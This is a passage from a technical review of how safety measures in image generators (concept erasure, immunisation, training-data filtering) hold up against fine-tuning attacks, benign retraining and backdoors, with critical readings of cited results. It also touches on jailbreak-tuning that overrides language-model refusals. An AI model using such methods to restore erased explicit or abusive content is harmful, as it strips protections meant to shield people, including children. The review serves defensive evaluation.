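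On Stable Diffusion, the attack's success rate rose with more training, from 11.93% after a quarter of the training to 21.75%, 27.02% and finally 32.98%. It was still rising when training stopped, so the final score isn't an upper limit. On FLUX, it fell from 21.40% to 17.89%, then rose to 22.11% and 38.25%. Each point comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The same attack on the same ESD-protected FLUX model scored 33.33% in the main comparison.

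A complete CSR attack took about 2.4 minutes on Stable Diffusion and five on FLUX, using one data-centre GPU. The slowest prompt attack took up to 52 minutes per prompt, whereas CSR changes the model once and then works with any number of prompts. The attack also left the models usable. For the ESD models, FID (lower is better) fell from 16.02 to 15.97 on Stable Diffusion and from 21.88 to 20.06 on FLUX.

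Tae and colleagues found similar effects for other concepts. For violence, the average rose from 39.04% to 59.92% on Stable Diffusion and from 21.33% to 71.44% on FLUX, although the Stable Diffusion models already had much of that score before the attack. For painters' styles, CSR came first in ten of twelve comparisons and fell short by two percentage points in the other two, a difference of one image out of 50.

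A further test covered everyday objects, scenes and relationships such as "A kiss B". The researchers first dropped concepts that the detector didn't recognise in the original models' images, seven of 30 on Stable Diffusion and nine on FLUX. This avoids the problem with the cassette player. On Stable Diffusion after ESD, CSR raised detection of the remaining objects from 1% to 56%, and of relationships from 0% to 38%.

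The comparison leaves out the adversarially trained methods, such as AdvUnlearn and STEREO, and tests some erasure methods only in adapted form. For example, Tae and colleagues applied only MACE's closed-form editing stage to FLUX, without the LoRAs that account for much of the erasure in the full method. The jump from 2.11% to 58.25% in that row therefore shows little about how the full method would hold up on FLUX.

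### What the attacker gains when the original is public

CSR requires the weights of both the original and the protected model. Tae and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their threat model to protected versions of public models. An attacker who wants explicit images can therefore run the original model instead. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced explicit images more often than four of its six protected versions did after CSR.

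On FLUX, the attacked models exceeded the original, but the attacker would probably get at least as much by training the original the same way. The protected version is worth attacking only if it has some other advantage, such as image quality that someone has since improved.

CSR would matter more if a developer published only the protected model, since restoring the concept would then give attackers something they didn't already have. But CSR can't run as described without the original model. DreamBooth needs only the protected model and pictures of the concept, so Liu and Zhang's DreamBooth results are more relevant to such a developer, even though the attack is weaker against ESD. The CSR results still count against the claim that erasure protects a model whose weights are public, because a few minutes of training undid much of the erasure.

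A backdoor in the original model can also undermine concept erasure by secretly linking a harmless-looking trigger word to a concept. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (2025) reports that such backdoors can survive later erasure by any of six methods, with success rates of up to 82% for celebrities and 94% for objects.

### When an attack does worse than no attack

Fourteen of the 48 scores for the older attacks in the table are lower than the score for the same protected model without an attack. With AC on Stable Diffusion, ordinary prompts produced explicit nudity in 10.53% of images, but neither UnlearnDiffAtk nor P4D produced any. An attacker can always go back to the ordinary prompt, so a competent attack should do at least as well as no attack, apart from sampling error. A score clearly below the unattacked one suggests that the attack doesn't suit the model or the measure, so those zeros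 don't prove that AC is robust.

Sampling error explains some of the fourteen cases. On FLUX with AC, for example, P4D scored 17.19%, compared with 18.60% without an attack, a difference of four images out of 285. But sampling error can't explain a drop from 30 images to none.

Poor adaptation of the attacks probably doesn't explain most of the fourteen low scores. Eleven are on Stable Diffusion, and nine of those come from UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D running in their original code. Adaptation could explain some of the others. Tae and colleagues had to rebuild UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D to work with FLUX's text encoders, and when they moved ReFLUX to Stable Diffusion, they switched off two parts that made training unstable.

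The choice of nudity measure explains more of the low scores. Under a looser measure that also counts bare bellies and armpits, ten of the eleven low scores on Stable Diffusion rise above the unattacked model's. The prompts from these attacks produced more bare skin but less explicit nudity, so the attacks had a different goal from the one measured in the table.

Other studies also suggest that the older attacks underperformed here. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against ESD on Stable Diffusion 3.51% of the time here, but between 73% and 80% in the tests by Li, Yin, Mansi and their colleagues. Different prompts and ways of judging nudity must account for part of the gap, but even under the looser measure the attack reached only 16.84%. On violence, P4D scored 6.64% against each of three protected versions of FLUX, which would be a surprising coincidence with 768 images per model. CSR's lead over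 the older attacks is therefore probably larger than it would be if they had been well tuned.

The same check flags one of Liu and Zhang's results. UCE had barely erased golf balls, which still appeared in 68.5% of images, yet after DreamBooth they appeared in only 15.0%. This low rate doesn't show that UCE resisted the attack, because UCE had mostly failed to remove the concept beforehand. DreamBooth also did relatively badly on golf balls in the ESD model, which suggests that the attack or the images it used were poorly suited to this object.

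### Training a model to resist retraining

Unlike concept erasure, which changes what a model draws now, immunisation tries to change what the model can learn later. The developer looks for weights from which harmful fine-tuning makes little progress, even with good training images of the concept, while harmless fine-tuning still works. If this succeeded, an attacker could no longer easily restore or add a harmful concept by fine-tuning the published weights.

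Zheng and Yeh brought this idea to image generators in 2023 with IMMA. According to *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025), one step of IMMA's training imitates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on the unwanted concept, and another adjusts the weights to make that fine-tuning less effective. The developer has to repeat the process for each type of fine-tuning, such as DreamBooth or LoRA. Abdalla and colleagues also found that IMMA made the model worse at generating and learning safe concepts.

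Their own method, GIFT, aims to avoid both problems. It alternates between two kinds of training step:

1. On safe pictures, it adjusts the whole U-Net to reduce the ordinary training loss, so that the model keeps its general abilities.
2. On pictures of the unwanted concept, it adjusts only the cross-attention layers, to reduce a separate immunisation loss.

That second loss is

$$L_{\text{immunise}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon\|^2 + \beta\sum_j \|h_j - n_j\|^2$$

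The first term is the negative of the ordinary training loss, so reducing it makes the model worse at predicting noise in pictures of the concept. The second term pushes $h_j$, the output of the U-Net's $j$-th layer, towards $n_j$, which is random noise with the same mean and variance. The error is averaged over the output's entries, and $\beta$ sets the term's weight.

Abdalla and colleagues add the second term because a model may give bad final predictions while its inner layers still carry information about the concept. An attacker could then restore the concept by repairing the final layers. They rely on the data processing inequality, a result from information theory that later stages of a calculation can't contain more information about the input than earlier stages passed on. Removing the information from the inner layers should therefore limit what reaches the output.

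However, the inequality applies only while the model's weights are fixed. Fine-tuning changes the weights using new images of the concept, so the layers may learn to carry the information again. Experiments are needed to determine whether they do so slowly enough to protect the model.

To a first approximation, alternating the two steps has the same effect as adding them together. The difference is a correction that depends on how the immunisation loss curves in the direction of the safe-picture step. Abdalla and colleagues also credit this correction with keeping the two aims from working against each other. But it is proportional to the product of two step sizes, so it is small in each round, and any gain would have to build up over many rounds.

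GIFT also differs from IMMA in that it never simulates an attack during training. This lets the developer run one immunisation for several kinds of fine-tuning, but the training does not test whether an attacker could undo the immunisation, so all the evidence for resistance comes from attacks carried out afterwards.

### How GIFT performed

Abdalla and colleagues tested GIFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 26 objects, ten artists' styles and pornographic images. They used separate pictures for the immunisation and the attack, and most of the attacks followed DreamBooth. The comparison models varied:

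| Concept | Compared with | Result of harmful fine-tuning on GIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Particular objects, such as a plush tortoise | Undefended model, IMMA | Learned less than the undefended model, usually more than IMMA |
| Artists' styles | ESD, IMMA | Noise at first, later near-copies of the training pictures |
| Pornographic images | ESD, IMMA, both combined | Noisy or failed images |

On safe objects, the GIFT models scored close to the undefended model, while the IMMA models scored much lower. Abdalla and colleagues see GIFT's weaker resistance on objects as a trade-off for keeping the model usable.

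When fine-tuned on Van Gogh's style, the ESD model regained it within 100 steps and could apply it to a cat, a subject missing from the training pictures. The IMMA model produced noise throughout. GIFT also blocked the style until about step 600, after which the model began to reproduce its training pictures and ignore the request for a cat. An attacker who wants new paintings in the style gains little from copies of pictures they already have. But a judge could call the result a success or a failure, depending on when the test stopped and whether they checked the subject as well as the style.

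Abdalla and colleagues conclude that, for an attacker, fine-tuning an ESD model is essentially the same as fine-tuning ordinary Stable Diffusion. If so, ESD gives no protection against retraining. They seem to base this conclusion on the shape of the ESD model's learning curve, which resembles the curves reported earlier for ordinary diffusion models. Training the original model on the same Van Gogh pictures would have been a more direct test.

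After immunising a model against pornographic images, Abdalla and colleagues trained it on a harmless prompt. This improved its pictures of safe concepts, as they had hoped, but unexpectedly also made the model harder to retrain on explicit ones. They leave the explanation to future work. Since ordinary fine-tuning can bring erased concepts back, researchers need to repeat the experiment with other harmless data before a developer relies on the finding.

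### Attacks that GIFT has yet to face

Apart from DreamBooth, the reported tests include one LoRA attack, in which an ESD model regained the concept and the GIFT model didn't. That is a useful check, because GIFT's training used neither method. It still leaves out several things that a determined attacker could do:

- **Use different pictures.** For each artist, Abdalla and colleagues generated 40 images with similar prompts and divided them between defence and attack. The attack pictures therefore closely resembled the ones the model had been immunised against. Photographs of real paintings would be a harder test.
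- **Adjust the attack.** Noise after a standard attack could mean that the model resists learning, or only that the attack's settings didn't suit it.
- **Use the public original.** Stable Diffusion 1.5 is freely available, so an attacker could train an immunised version to imitate it, as CSR does with erased models. As with CSR, this would matter in practice only if the immunised version had something the original lacked.

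Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge that GIFT needs a representative set of unwanted images, which a developer may find hard to assemble, and that it handles one concept at a time. They say it may also damage safe concepts that look like the unwanted one, and they don't claim that it would withstand more sophisticated fine-tuning.

### Testing many kinds of tampering

Research on language models has gone further in testing this kind of defence. TamperBench, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, includes full and LoRA fine-tuning on harmful data, training in other languages, training with a hidden trigger, and an attack that changes internal representations while the model runs. It also includes two kinds of harmless fine-tuning. A defence has to withstand all of them, because an attacker needs only one that works.

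A form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful requests worded to override its refusals, was the most damaging attack for 14 of the 21 models. For the other seven, a test with this attack alone would have understated the risk. The attack on internal representations did comparatively little damage to the models with seven or eight billion parameters, so a model that withstands it may still be vulnerable to fine-tuning.

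Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three language models, and none of the resulting 21 models resisted the full set of attacks while remaining useful. Some defences made the models much less useful but gave little protection. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' scores on a knowledge and reasoning test from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, yet harmfulness averaged at least 0.70 after malicious attacks. A published Llama model with a defence called TAR had a worst harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but it scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

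To make the test fair, the researchers also searched for better settings for two of the defences. They found the strongest version of a deliberately weakened attack on the undefended model, chose the defence settings that best resisted it, and then searched again for the best attack on the defended model. The last search matters most because a real attacker sees the finished defence and can adapt to it. In five of six cases, the better settings also reduced the damage to the model's abilities.

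These failures don't show that immunisation would fail in image generators. The TamperBench experiments cover models that know how to answer a harmful request but have learned to refuse, whereas GIFT tries to prevent a model from learning to draw something. Hossain and colleagues identify defences based on missing knowledge as a separate approach. Their toolkit could test these defences, but their experiments didn't. The same procedure can still be applied to GIFT by attacking each immunised model with full fine-tuning, LoRA and personalisation, and tuning each attack separately.

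## Experiments with ordinary fine-tuning

A protected model can lose its protection even when nobody is attacking it. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) describes an "unintentional attacker", such as a company that fine-tunes an image generator on a customer's harmless pictures. The model's images usually improve, so the company has little reason to check whether a suppressed concept has come back.

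Ordinary fine-tuning is also the control that separates the effect of retraining itself from the effect of training on pictures of the concept. Harmless pictures can't teach the model the concept again, so if the concept returns after training on them, it was probably still in the protected model.

### Seven erasure methods retrained on other subjects

Suriyakumar and colleagues, whose linear theory tries to explain resurgence, also measured resurgence in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. They first circulated the work in 2024 and presented it as a workshop poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The current version covers seven erasure methods, four of which (ESD, UCE, MACE and SalUn) appeared above. Of the other three, SDD and EraseDiff train the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt, and Scissorhands retrains the weights that matter most to the concept.

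After each erasure, the researchers fine-tuned the model on other subjects of the same kind:

- For 100 erased celebrities, they used 250 pictures of ten other celebrities.
- For Iron Man, they used pictures of nine other fictional characters.
- For automobiles, ships and birds, they used pictures of things such as trout, roses and oak trees.
- For hate, self-harm, violence and harassment, they used harmless prompts from the same collection as the unsafe test prompts.

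The table shows how often software found the erased concept in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 35.5% | not tested |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
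| Scissorhands | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

A good score before fine-tuning is a poor predictor of what happens afterwards. EraseDiff had almost completely removed the three objects, but they returned in 99.5% of images after ordinary fine-tuning.

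Some of the smaller changes are less informative. UCE's score for unsafe scenes barely changed, but UCE had removed little to begin with. It still produced unsafe images 64.9% of the time, on prompts for which at least 70% of sample images had been rated inappropriate. SalUn had also failed to erase the objects, and its results varied widely between random seeds. The Iron Man scores are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests that each was based on few images, so a rise from 0% to 10% may mean only three more images.

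Suriyakumar and colleagues report modest resurgence for MACE in all four tasks, but its score for objects fell slightly. The results for celebrities are similar on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with ESD rising from 29.1% to 92.9% and UCE from 0.2% to 0.4%.

The training pictures don't show the erased concept, but they are portraits of other celebrities, which are much closer to it than pictures of furniture would be, so "unrelated" overstates the difference. The experiment is a realistic test of fine-tuning a model to make better portraits, but weaker evidence about fine-tuning on something entirely different.

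### What affected the amount of resurgence

The erasure method mattered most. UCE, which calculates its edit directly, held up much better than the methods that erase by training. Its test was also harder, because the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of the UCE models but mostly used LoRA for the others. When they varied which weights they retrained, the erased celebrities appeared in at most 0.4% of UCE's images.

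Erasing more concepts at once increased resurgence only for ESD. For MACE, even light training caused resurgence. After MACE erased ten celebrities, 20 training steps on 250 pictures brought the detection rate to 12%, and a longer run on only 50 pictures brought it to 16%.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also report that an erased object sometimes appeared when the prompt asked for something else, such as an automobile in place of an airplane. This would be a particular problem because users could not avoid the concept by leaving it out of their prompts. But it was rare. The highest rate was 0.77%, for SDD after five objects were erased, and classifier errors could account for some of those cases.

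### Training on the nearest concepts first

In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) trained protected models on a series of subjects instead of a single mixed set. Each series had ten concepts, according to the paper's supplement. The targets included golf balls, Van Gogh's style, celebrities and explicit content. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to help find related concepts for the training.

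Aladawi and colleagues describe training the model first on the concepts closest in meaning to the erased one and then on more distant ones. The "revival point" is the earliest checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, at which the tester detects the erased concept.

*The Illusion of Unlearning* concludes that erased concepts revive even when the fine-tuning uses general or unrelated prompts. This is hard to establish from the point of revival alone, because the model trains on the nearest concepts first. If the erased concept reappears during training on the sixth concept, the cause may be the sixth concept or mostly the earlier training on the five nearer ones. A tester could separate the effect of distance from the erased concept from the effect of more training by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model on each concept for the same time, or by running the series in reverse.

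Choosing the nearest concepts also requires knowing what the developer erased. Alam and colleagues therefore assume an informed adversary who collects suitable harmless data. This is a useful stress test, but an ordinary user is unlikely to choose training pictures in that order.

In Aladawi and colleagues' own ten-stage version on Stable Diffusion 1.4, erased golf balls returned sooner than Van Gogh's erased style. With ESD-u, golf balls came back at checkpoint C1 and the style at C6. With ESD-x, golf balls came back at C4 and the style never did. But in tests by Suriyakumar and colleagues, a version of ESD that mainly changed the same cross-attention layers as ESD-x lost nearly all of its effect on celebrities. How well a method lasts on one concept therefore does not reliably predict how well it lasts on another.

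### SPQR: one score for safety, usefulness and durability

SPQR tests eleven safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and some of them on newer models, including FLUX. Its name stands for four measures, each on a scale up to 1:

- **Safety** is the share of images from harmful prompts that two automatic judges consider safe before fine-tuning.
- **Prompt adherence** is the model's CLIP score divided by that of Stable Diffusion 3.
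- **Quality** is based on FID and scaled so that the best method compared gets almost 1 and the worst almost 0.
- **Robustness** depends on how much harmful output changes after harmless fine-tuning.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four:

$$\text{SPQR} = \frac{4}{\frac{1}{S}+\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{R}}$$

The overall score is a harmonic mean, so a single low value reduces it sharply. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, ESD scores at least 0.936 on the first three measures, but its robustness of 0.291 after training on captions in other languages lowers its overall score to 0.607.

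Alam and colleagues fine-tuned on about 5,000 ordinary captioned photographs, on captions in Arabic, French, Spanish and Hindi, and on artistic and medical images. The table gives the overall scores of seven methods after full fine-tuning. The first column is the harmonic mean of only safety, adherence and quality, calculated from the published values.

| Method | Without robustness | Ordinary photographs | Other languages | Art and medicine |
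|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.950 | 0.866 | 0.607 | 0.852 |
| RECE | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.886 | 0.923 |
| UCE | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.809 | 0.915 |
| STEREO | 0.939 | 0.689 | 0.652 | 0.908 |
| MACE | 0.929 | 0.842 | 0.878 | 0.898 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.870 | 0.411 | 0.374 | 0.582 |
| SalUn | 0.840 | 0.809 | 0.743 | 0.848 |

When robustness is left out, ESD ranks first among all eleven methods. It falls to third after training on ordinary photographs and to seventh after training in other languages. RECE ranks first in all three fine-tuning tests, although a learned word vector easily defeats it. AdvUnlearn shows the opposite pattern, as its training against adversarial inputs gives it little protection against fine-tuning.

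Lighter retraining, such as LoRA, isn't always safer. On ordinary photographs, LoRA raised STEREO's robustness from 0.383 to 0.923 but lowered UCE's from 0.942 to 0.819 and AdvUnlearn's from 0.159 to 0.087. In a separate test of four methods, robustness fell as the LoRA add-on got larger.

Fine-tuning also improved FID for all eleven methods, and no method's prompt adherence got worse. A user who checked only those two measures would think the update had succeeded. EraseDiff, whose erasure had badly damaged its images, had the largest improvement in FID, so training that repairs a model may also restore its ability to draw the erased concept.

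The robustness scores themselves are difficult to interpret. If $\Delta_h$ is the harmfulness score after fine-tuning minus the score before, the published formula is

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta_h}}$$

When nothing changes, $\Delta_h$ is zero and $R$ is 0.5, not 1. A value above 0.5 means the model became safer. By this formula, seven of the eleven methods became safer after training on ordinary photographs, including ESD at 0.684.

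However, some published scores can't come from this formula. SalUn's safety score of 0.998 means only 0.2% of its images were harmful. Even if fine-tuning removed all of them, $R$ would reach only 0.55, but SalUn scores 0.726 after full fine-tuning and 1.000 after LoRA. Doubling the formula would make 1 mean "no change" and would fit the LoRA score, though the paper doesn't describe that step. The safety and robustness scores may also come from different prompts.

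Under either version, low robustness corresponds to a surprisingly small change. FMN has the lowest $R$ on ordinary photographs, at 0.149. If harmfulness is in percentage points, as the safety formula implies, FMN's harmful output rose by only 1.7 to 2.5 points. The automatic judges disagree with people on roughly one image in ten, so confirming such a small rise requires a large sample. The ranking may still be informative, but readers can't use $R$ to tell how often a suppressed concept returned.

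The paper also gives conflicting overall scores for RECE in the general test, 0.608 in the text and 0.956 in the table. The four component scores produce 0.956.

In a preliminary test, Alam and colleagues repeated the original safety procedure after fine-tuning. This recovered 86% of the original safety level for RECE, 81% for ESD and 60% for FMN. Repeating the procedure may therefore help a company that retrains its own models. RECE's figure is odd, however, because the main test suggests that it lost little or no safety during fine-tuning.

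### Fifty prompts and human judges

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, had people label the images. They also gave the original model the same fine-tuning as the protected one, a control that the other studies lack.

For the safety test, they used UCE to suppress unsafe content, then trained the models on 1,220 captioned pictures in the style of the manga series *Naruto*. One of the training methods was DoRA, a variant of LoRA. Each model generated images for the same 50 prompts. The table gives the number of images in each category, with a separate column for images that Stable Diffusion's own filter had replaced with black squares.

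| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4, original | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| SD 1.4, UCE | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Original, full fine-tuning | 29 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| UCE, full fine-tuning | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Original, LoRA | 26 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| UCE, LoRA | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Original, DoRA | 34 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| UCE, DoRA | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| FLUX, original | 37 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
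| FLUX, UCE | 43 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| FLUX original, fine-tuned | 38 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| FLUX UCE, fine-tuned | 40 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The unsafe column suggests that fine-tuning undid most of the edit. UCE had reduced the number of unsafe images on Stable Diffusion from 10 to 2, and fine-tuning raised it to between 5 and 11. After full fine-tuning, the protected model and the original each produced 8.

The black images make this conclusion doubtful. The filter blocks images it classifies as explicit, so many of the black images may have been unsafe. If all of them count as unsafe, the UCE model had nine unsafe images before fine-tuning, eight after full fine-tuning and five after DoRA. The original model had 18 and 16 after the same two kinds of training, so the edit would have survived both. Only LoRA would still show a clear loss, with 15 unsafe images against 18 for its control. Switching the filter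 off for every model would have resolved this doubt.

Samples of this size can reveal a large change but not a small one. For two unsafe images out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from about 1% to 13%, and for 11 it runs from 13% to 35%. If the two models were equally safe and their images independent, a gap at least as large as the one between two and 11 would occur only about 1.5% of the time, and a gap at least as large as the rise from three to seven on FLUX would occur about a third of the time. To detect a true rise from 6% to 14% in four out of five experiments, a tester would need about 220 independent prompts per model.

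Comparing the models image by image would help, but the published changes for FLUX are inconsistent. He and colleagues report that 12 of the protected model's 43 safe images were no longer labelled safe after fine-tuning, leaving 31. To reach the reported total of 40 safe images, nine others would have had to become safe, but only seven images had not been labelled safe before fine-tuning.

The sample also does not support a ranking of fine-tuning methods. According to the paper's summary, DoRA erases edits most strongly, but in the paper's safety test, the fewest unsafe images appeared after fine-tuning with DoRA.

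The same study tested whether UCE's reduction of gender stereotypes survived fine-tuning, using six professions and a bias score on which 0 means equal numbers of men and women. The average score was 0.77 for the original model and 0.55 after UCE. When the edited model was then fine-tuned, the average was 0.61 with full fine-tuning, 0.55 with DoRA and 0.49 with LoRA. He and colleagues count any change in the score as a loss, even a move towards equality. The largest loss they report is such a move, from 0.53 to 0.24 for teachers after LoRA. These results show that fine-tuning can change an edit's effect unpredictably, but not that it generally reverses the edit.

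### Defences that prepare for later training

Immunisation tries to obstruct training on the unwanted concept itself. A developer who worries about accidentally restoring that concept needs an erasure that survives training on harmless subjects without making that training difficult.

One approach is to simulate later training while erasing the concept. Aladawi and colleagues describe Meta-Unlearning as having two nested levels. The inner level simulates fine-tuning that would revive the concept, and the outer level adjusts the weights so that such training damages related harmless concepts instead. This takes a lot of memory and may not protect against kinds of training that the simulation left out.

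ResAlign, which Li, Gu and colleagues proposed in 2025, also aims to make safety-driven unlearning resilient to later fine-tuning. Alam and colleagues cite it as earlier evidence that harmless training weakens safety, but they didn't include it among the eleven methods they tested. SPQR therefore gives no independent comparison of ResAlign with the stronger methods it tested, such as RECE.

Projected Gradient Unlearning, or PGU, adds a short training stage to a model that has already undergone erasure. It works like this:

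1. The developer chooses harmless "retain" concepts that look like the erased one. For a golf ball, these include ping-pong balls, pearls and eggs. The program runs their prompts through the U-Net and records the inputs $r$ to each layer.
2. For each layer, the program finds the main directions in which those inputs lie. It keeps enough directions to account for a chosen share $\gamma$ of their total size and builds a matrix $P$ that projects onto them.
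3. The program continues training. For an ESD model, it uses ESD's original erasure target. Before each update, it replaces the gradient $g$ with

$$g_{\perp} = g - gP$$

The update then has no component along the retained directions. If the input $r$ lies entirely within them, the extra training does not change the layer's output for $r$.

This guarantee protects the retained concepts, not the erasure. The projection applies only while the developer is hardening the model. Someone who later downloads and fine-tunes it will use ordinary gradients, which can move the weights in any direction. The algebra therefore doesn't establish Aladawi and colleagues' claim that PGU ensures later fine-tuning can't undo the erasure. Only the experiments can show how much PGU helps.

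The experiments tested four erasure methods on two concepts. A concept counted as revived if a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of images and the CLIP score was no more than 0.02 below the original model's. The percentages in the table are the highest classifier scores during the ten stages of fine-tuning.

| Erased model | Revival without PGU | Revival with PGU |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, Van Gogh | C6 (71.4%) | None (28.6%) |
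| ESD-u, golf ball | C1 (75.0%) | C4 (40.0%) |
| ESD-x, Van Gogh | None (19%) | None (14%) |
| ESD-x, golf ball | C4 (55.0%) | C4 |
| UCE, Van Gogh | None (24%) | None (14%) |
| Receler, Van Gogh | None (0%) | None (0%) |
| Receler, golf ball | None (20%) | None (25%) |

UCE's golf-ball model isn't in the table because the erasure had failed beforehand. It reached 95% with or without PGU.

The clearest improvement is for Van Gogh's style with ESD-u. PGU more than halved the peak score, to 28.6%, but this counts as complete protection only because it is just below the 30% threshold. For the golf ball, PGU delayed revival but did not prevent it. Aladawi and colleagues call this a fourfold improvement, from C1 to C4. That is right if C1 means 50 training images, as their text says. But one of their figures starts at C0 with 50 images, in which case revival would be delayed from 100 images to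 250.

PGU delayed the golf ball's return until C4 when the retain concepts were objects that looked similar, but only until C2 when they were other sports balls. This supports the view that visual similarity matters more than category, though the evidence comes from a single erased object.

Meta-Unlearning did better on the golf ball, which never revived, and worse on Van Gogh, which revived at C7. PGU took about six minutes and 12 GB of graphics memory, while Meta-Unlearning took two hours and more than 40 GB. Aladawi and colleagues attribute the mixed results to how models store styles and objects, but one style and one object are too few to establish a general rule.

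The projection may not account for all of the gain, because hardening an ESD model also adds 100 steps of erasure. The experiments lack a control that runs those steps without the projection, which would show how much of the delay comes from erasing for longer. The researchers also chose the best $\gamma$ separately for each concept, using results from the same fine-tuning series, so a new series would be a fairer test.

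All of these experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, and none covered nudity or violence. They also need to measure how well the hardened models learned their new subjects, because a model that learned nothing from fine-tuning would show no revival either.

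## Experiments with models trained on filtered data

Erasure and immunisation both start from a model that has already learned the concept, whereas data filtering is meant to stop the model from learning it. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow recommendations from child-safety organisations, which include filtering pictures of children out of training data to prevent a generator from producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM). When Creţu and colleagues released their study in December 2025, they knew of no earlier test of whether this filtering works.

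### Two models that differ in their data

Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of a filter. The Stable Diffusion 2 models were trained on filtered data, but they also have a different text encoder and a higher resolution than version 1, and either difference could change the images they generate. Creţu and colleagues therefore trained pairs of models from scratch, one on a full dataset and one on a filtered copy, and kept the rest of the training the same.

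The two models in each pair were similar enough that the filter's effect was visible in individual images. Given the same prompt and seed, they often generated people with similar clothes, poses and backgrounds but different ages.

One pair of models used CC3M, a set of 2.3 million web pictures with cleaned-up captions. The other used LAION-Face, a set of 34.3 million pictures in which software had found a human face, with captions mostly as they appeared on the web. As developers usually do, the researchers trained only the U-Net from scratch, so the filter did not affect the other parts, which were already trained.

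The models in each pair still differed unintentionally in how much data they were trained on. Filtering removed more than a quarter of the pictures, and most of the removed pictures didn't show children. A third model, trained on a dataset with the same number of pictures removed at random, would have separated the effect of removing pictures of children from the effect of training on less data.

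### What the detectors missed

The researchers tested more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children in pictures, using a hand-labelled set. On CC3M, the best caption-only method found 58.8% of the pictures of children, and the best image-only method found 87.9%. The best method overall used both captions and images and found 93.9%, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures without children.

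The best detector for LAION-Face found 92.4% but was too slow and expensive to run on the whole dataset. The researchers used the CC3M detector instead, which found 87.3%. Running it still took nine days on eight data-centre GPUs.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Child pictures the filter found | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Share of all pictures removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Child pictures left, estimated | at least 9,800 | 519,000 |
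| Children's share of the remaining pictures | 0.6% | 2.1% |

The last row is calculated from the other figures. On CC3M, about three-quarters of the removed pictures were false alarms. The LAION-Face estimate is less precise than it looks, because the detection rate comes from only 237 child pictures. The Wilson interval for that rate is 82% to 91%, so between about 370,000 and 710,000 child pictures could remain in the dataset.

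Commercial generators are trained on billions of pictures, so a detector that finds 94% of pictures of children would miss millions. Checking by hand might find more, but few developers could afford it.

### Glasses as a harmless substitute

Nobody could legally or ethically measure how often these models produce CSAM, so Creţu and colleagues used a proxy concept, a child wearing glasses, where the glasses stood in for sexual content. The filter removed children but not glasses, just as a real filter for children would leave adult sexual content in the data. They chose glasses because, like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers see that person as a child.

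For most of the experiments, 1,135 paid raters judged the pictures. At least three people rated each picture on a seven-point scale, from very confident that it didn't show a child wearing glasses to very confident that it did. A rating counted as a success if the person was at least slightly confident that the picture showed one, and the success rate was the share of all ratings that were successes. Each rater saw pictures from only one condition, so they couldn't compare the filtered model's output with the unfiltered model's.

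### How much harder the filter made it

The table shows how many queries an attacker would need for a 95% chance of at least one success, and how much lower the raters' confidence was than for the unfiltered model's pictures.

| Attack on the filtered model | Queries, CC3M | Queries, LAION-Face | Lost confidence, CC3M | Lost confidence, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompts | 12 | 9 | 2.38 points | 2.06 points |
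| Automated prompt search | 9 | 7 | 1.88 points | 1.75 points |
| Simple prompts after fine-tuning | 1 more than unfiltered | same as unfiltered | 0.90 points | 0.42 points |

The paper gives the number of queries for the unfiltered models only as lines on a graph. A news release from CISPA, the German research centre where Creţu works, puts the extra effort at up to about ten queries (Koltermann, 2026, *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*), so the unfiltered CC3M model must have needed about two.

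If so, needing two queries implies a success rate of at least 78% per picture, and needing 12 implies 22% to 24%. The filter therefore removed more than two-thirds of the successes, but a determined attacker could make up for that by generating only ten more pictures.

The same reduction could matter more on a hosted service with other safety measures. Suppose an output filter independently blocks 99% of successful pictures. An attacker would then need about 380 queries if the model's own success rate were 78%, but about 1,300 if it were 23%. A provider is more likely to notice an account that makes that many attempts. Creţu and colleagues tested data filtering only on its own and left combinations with other defences for future research.

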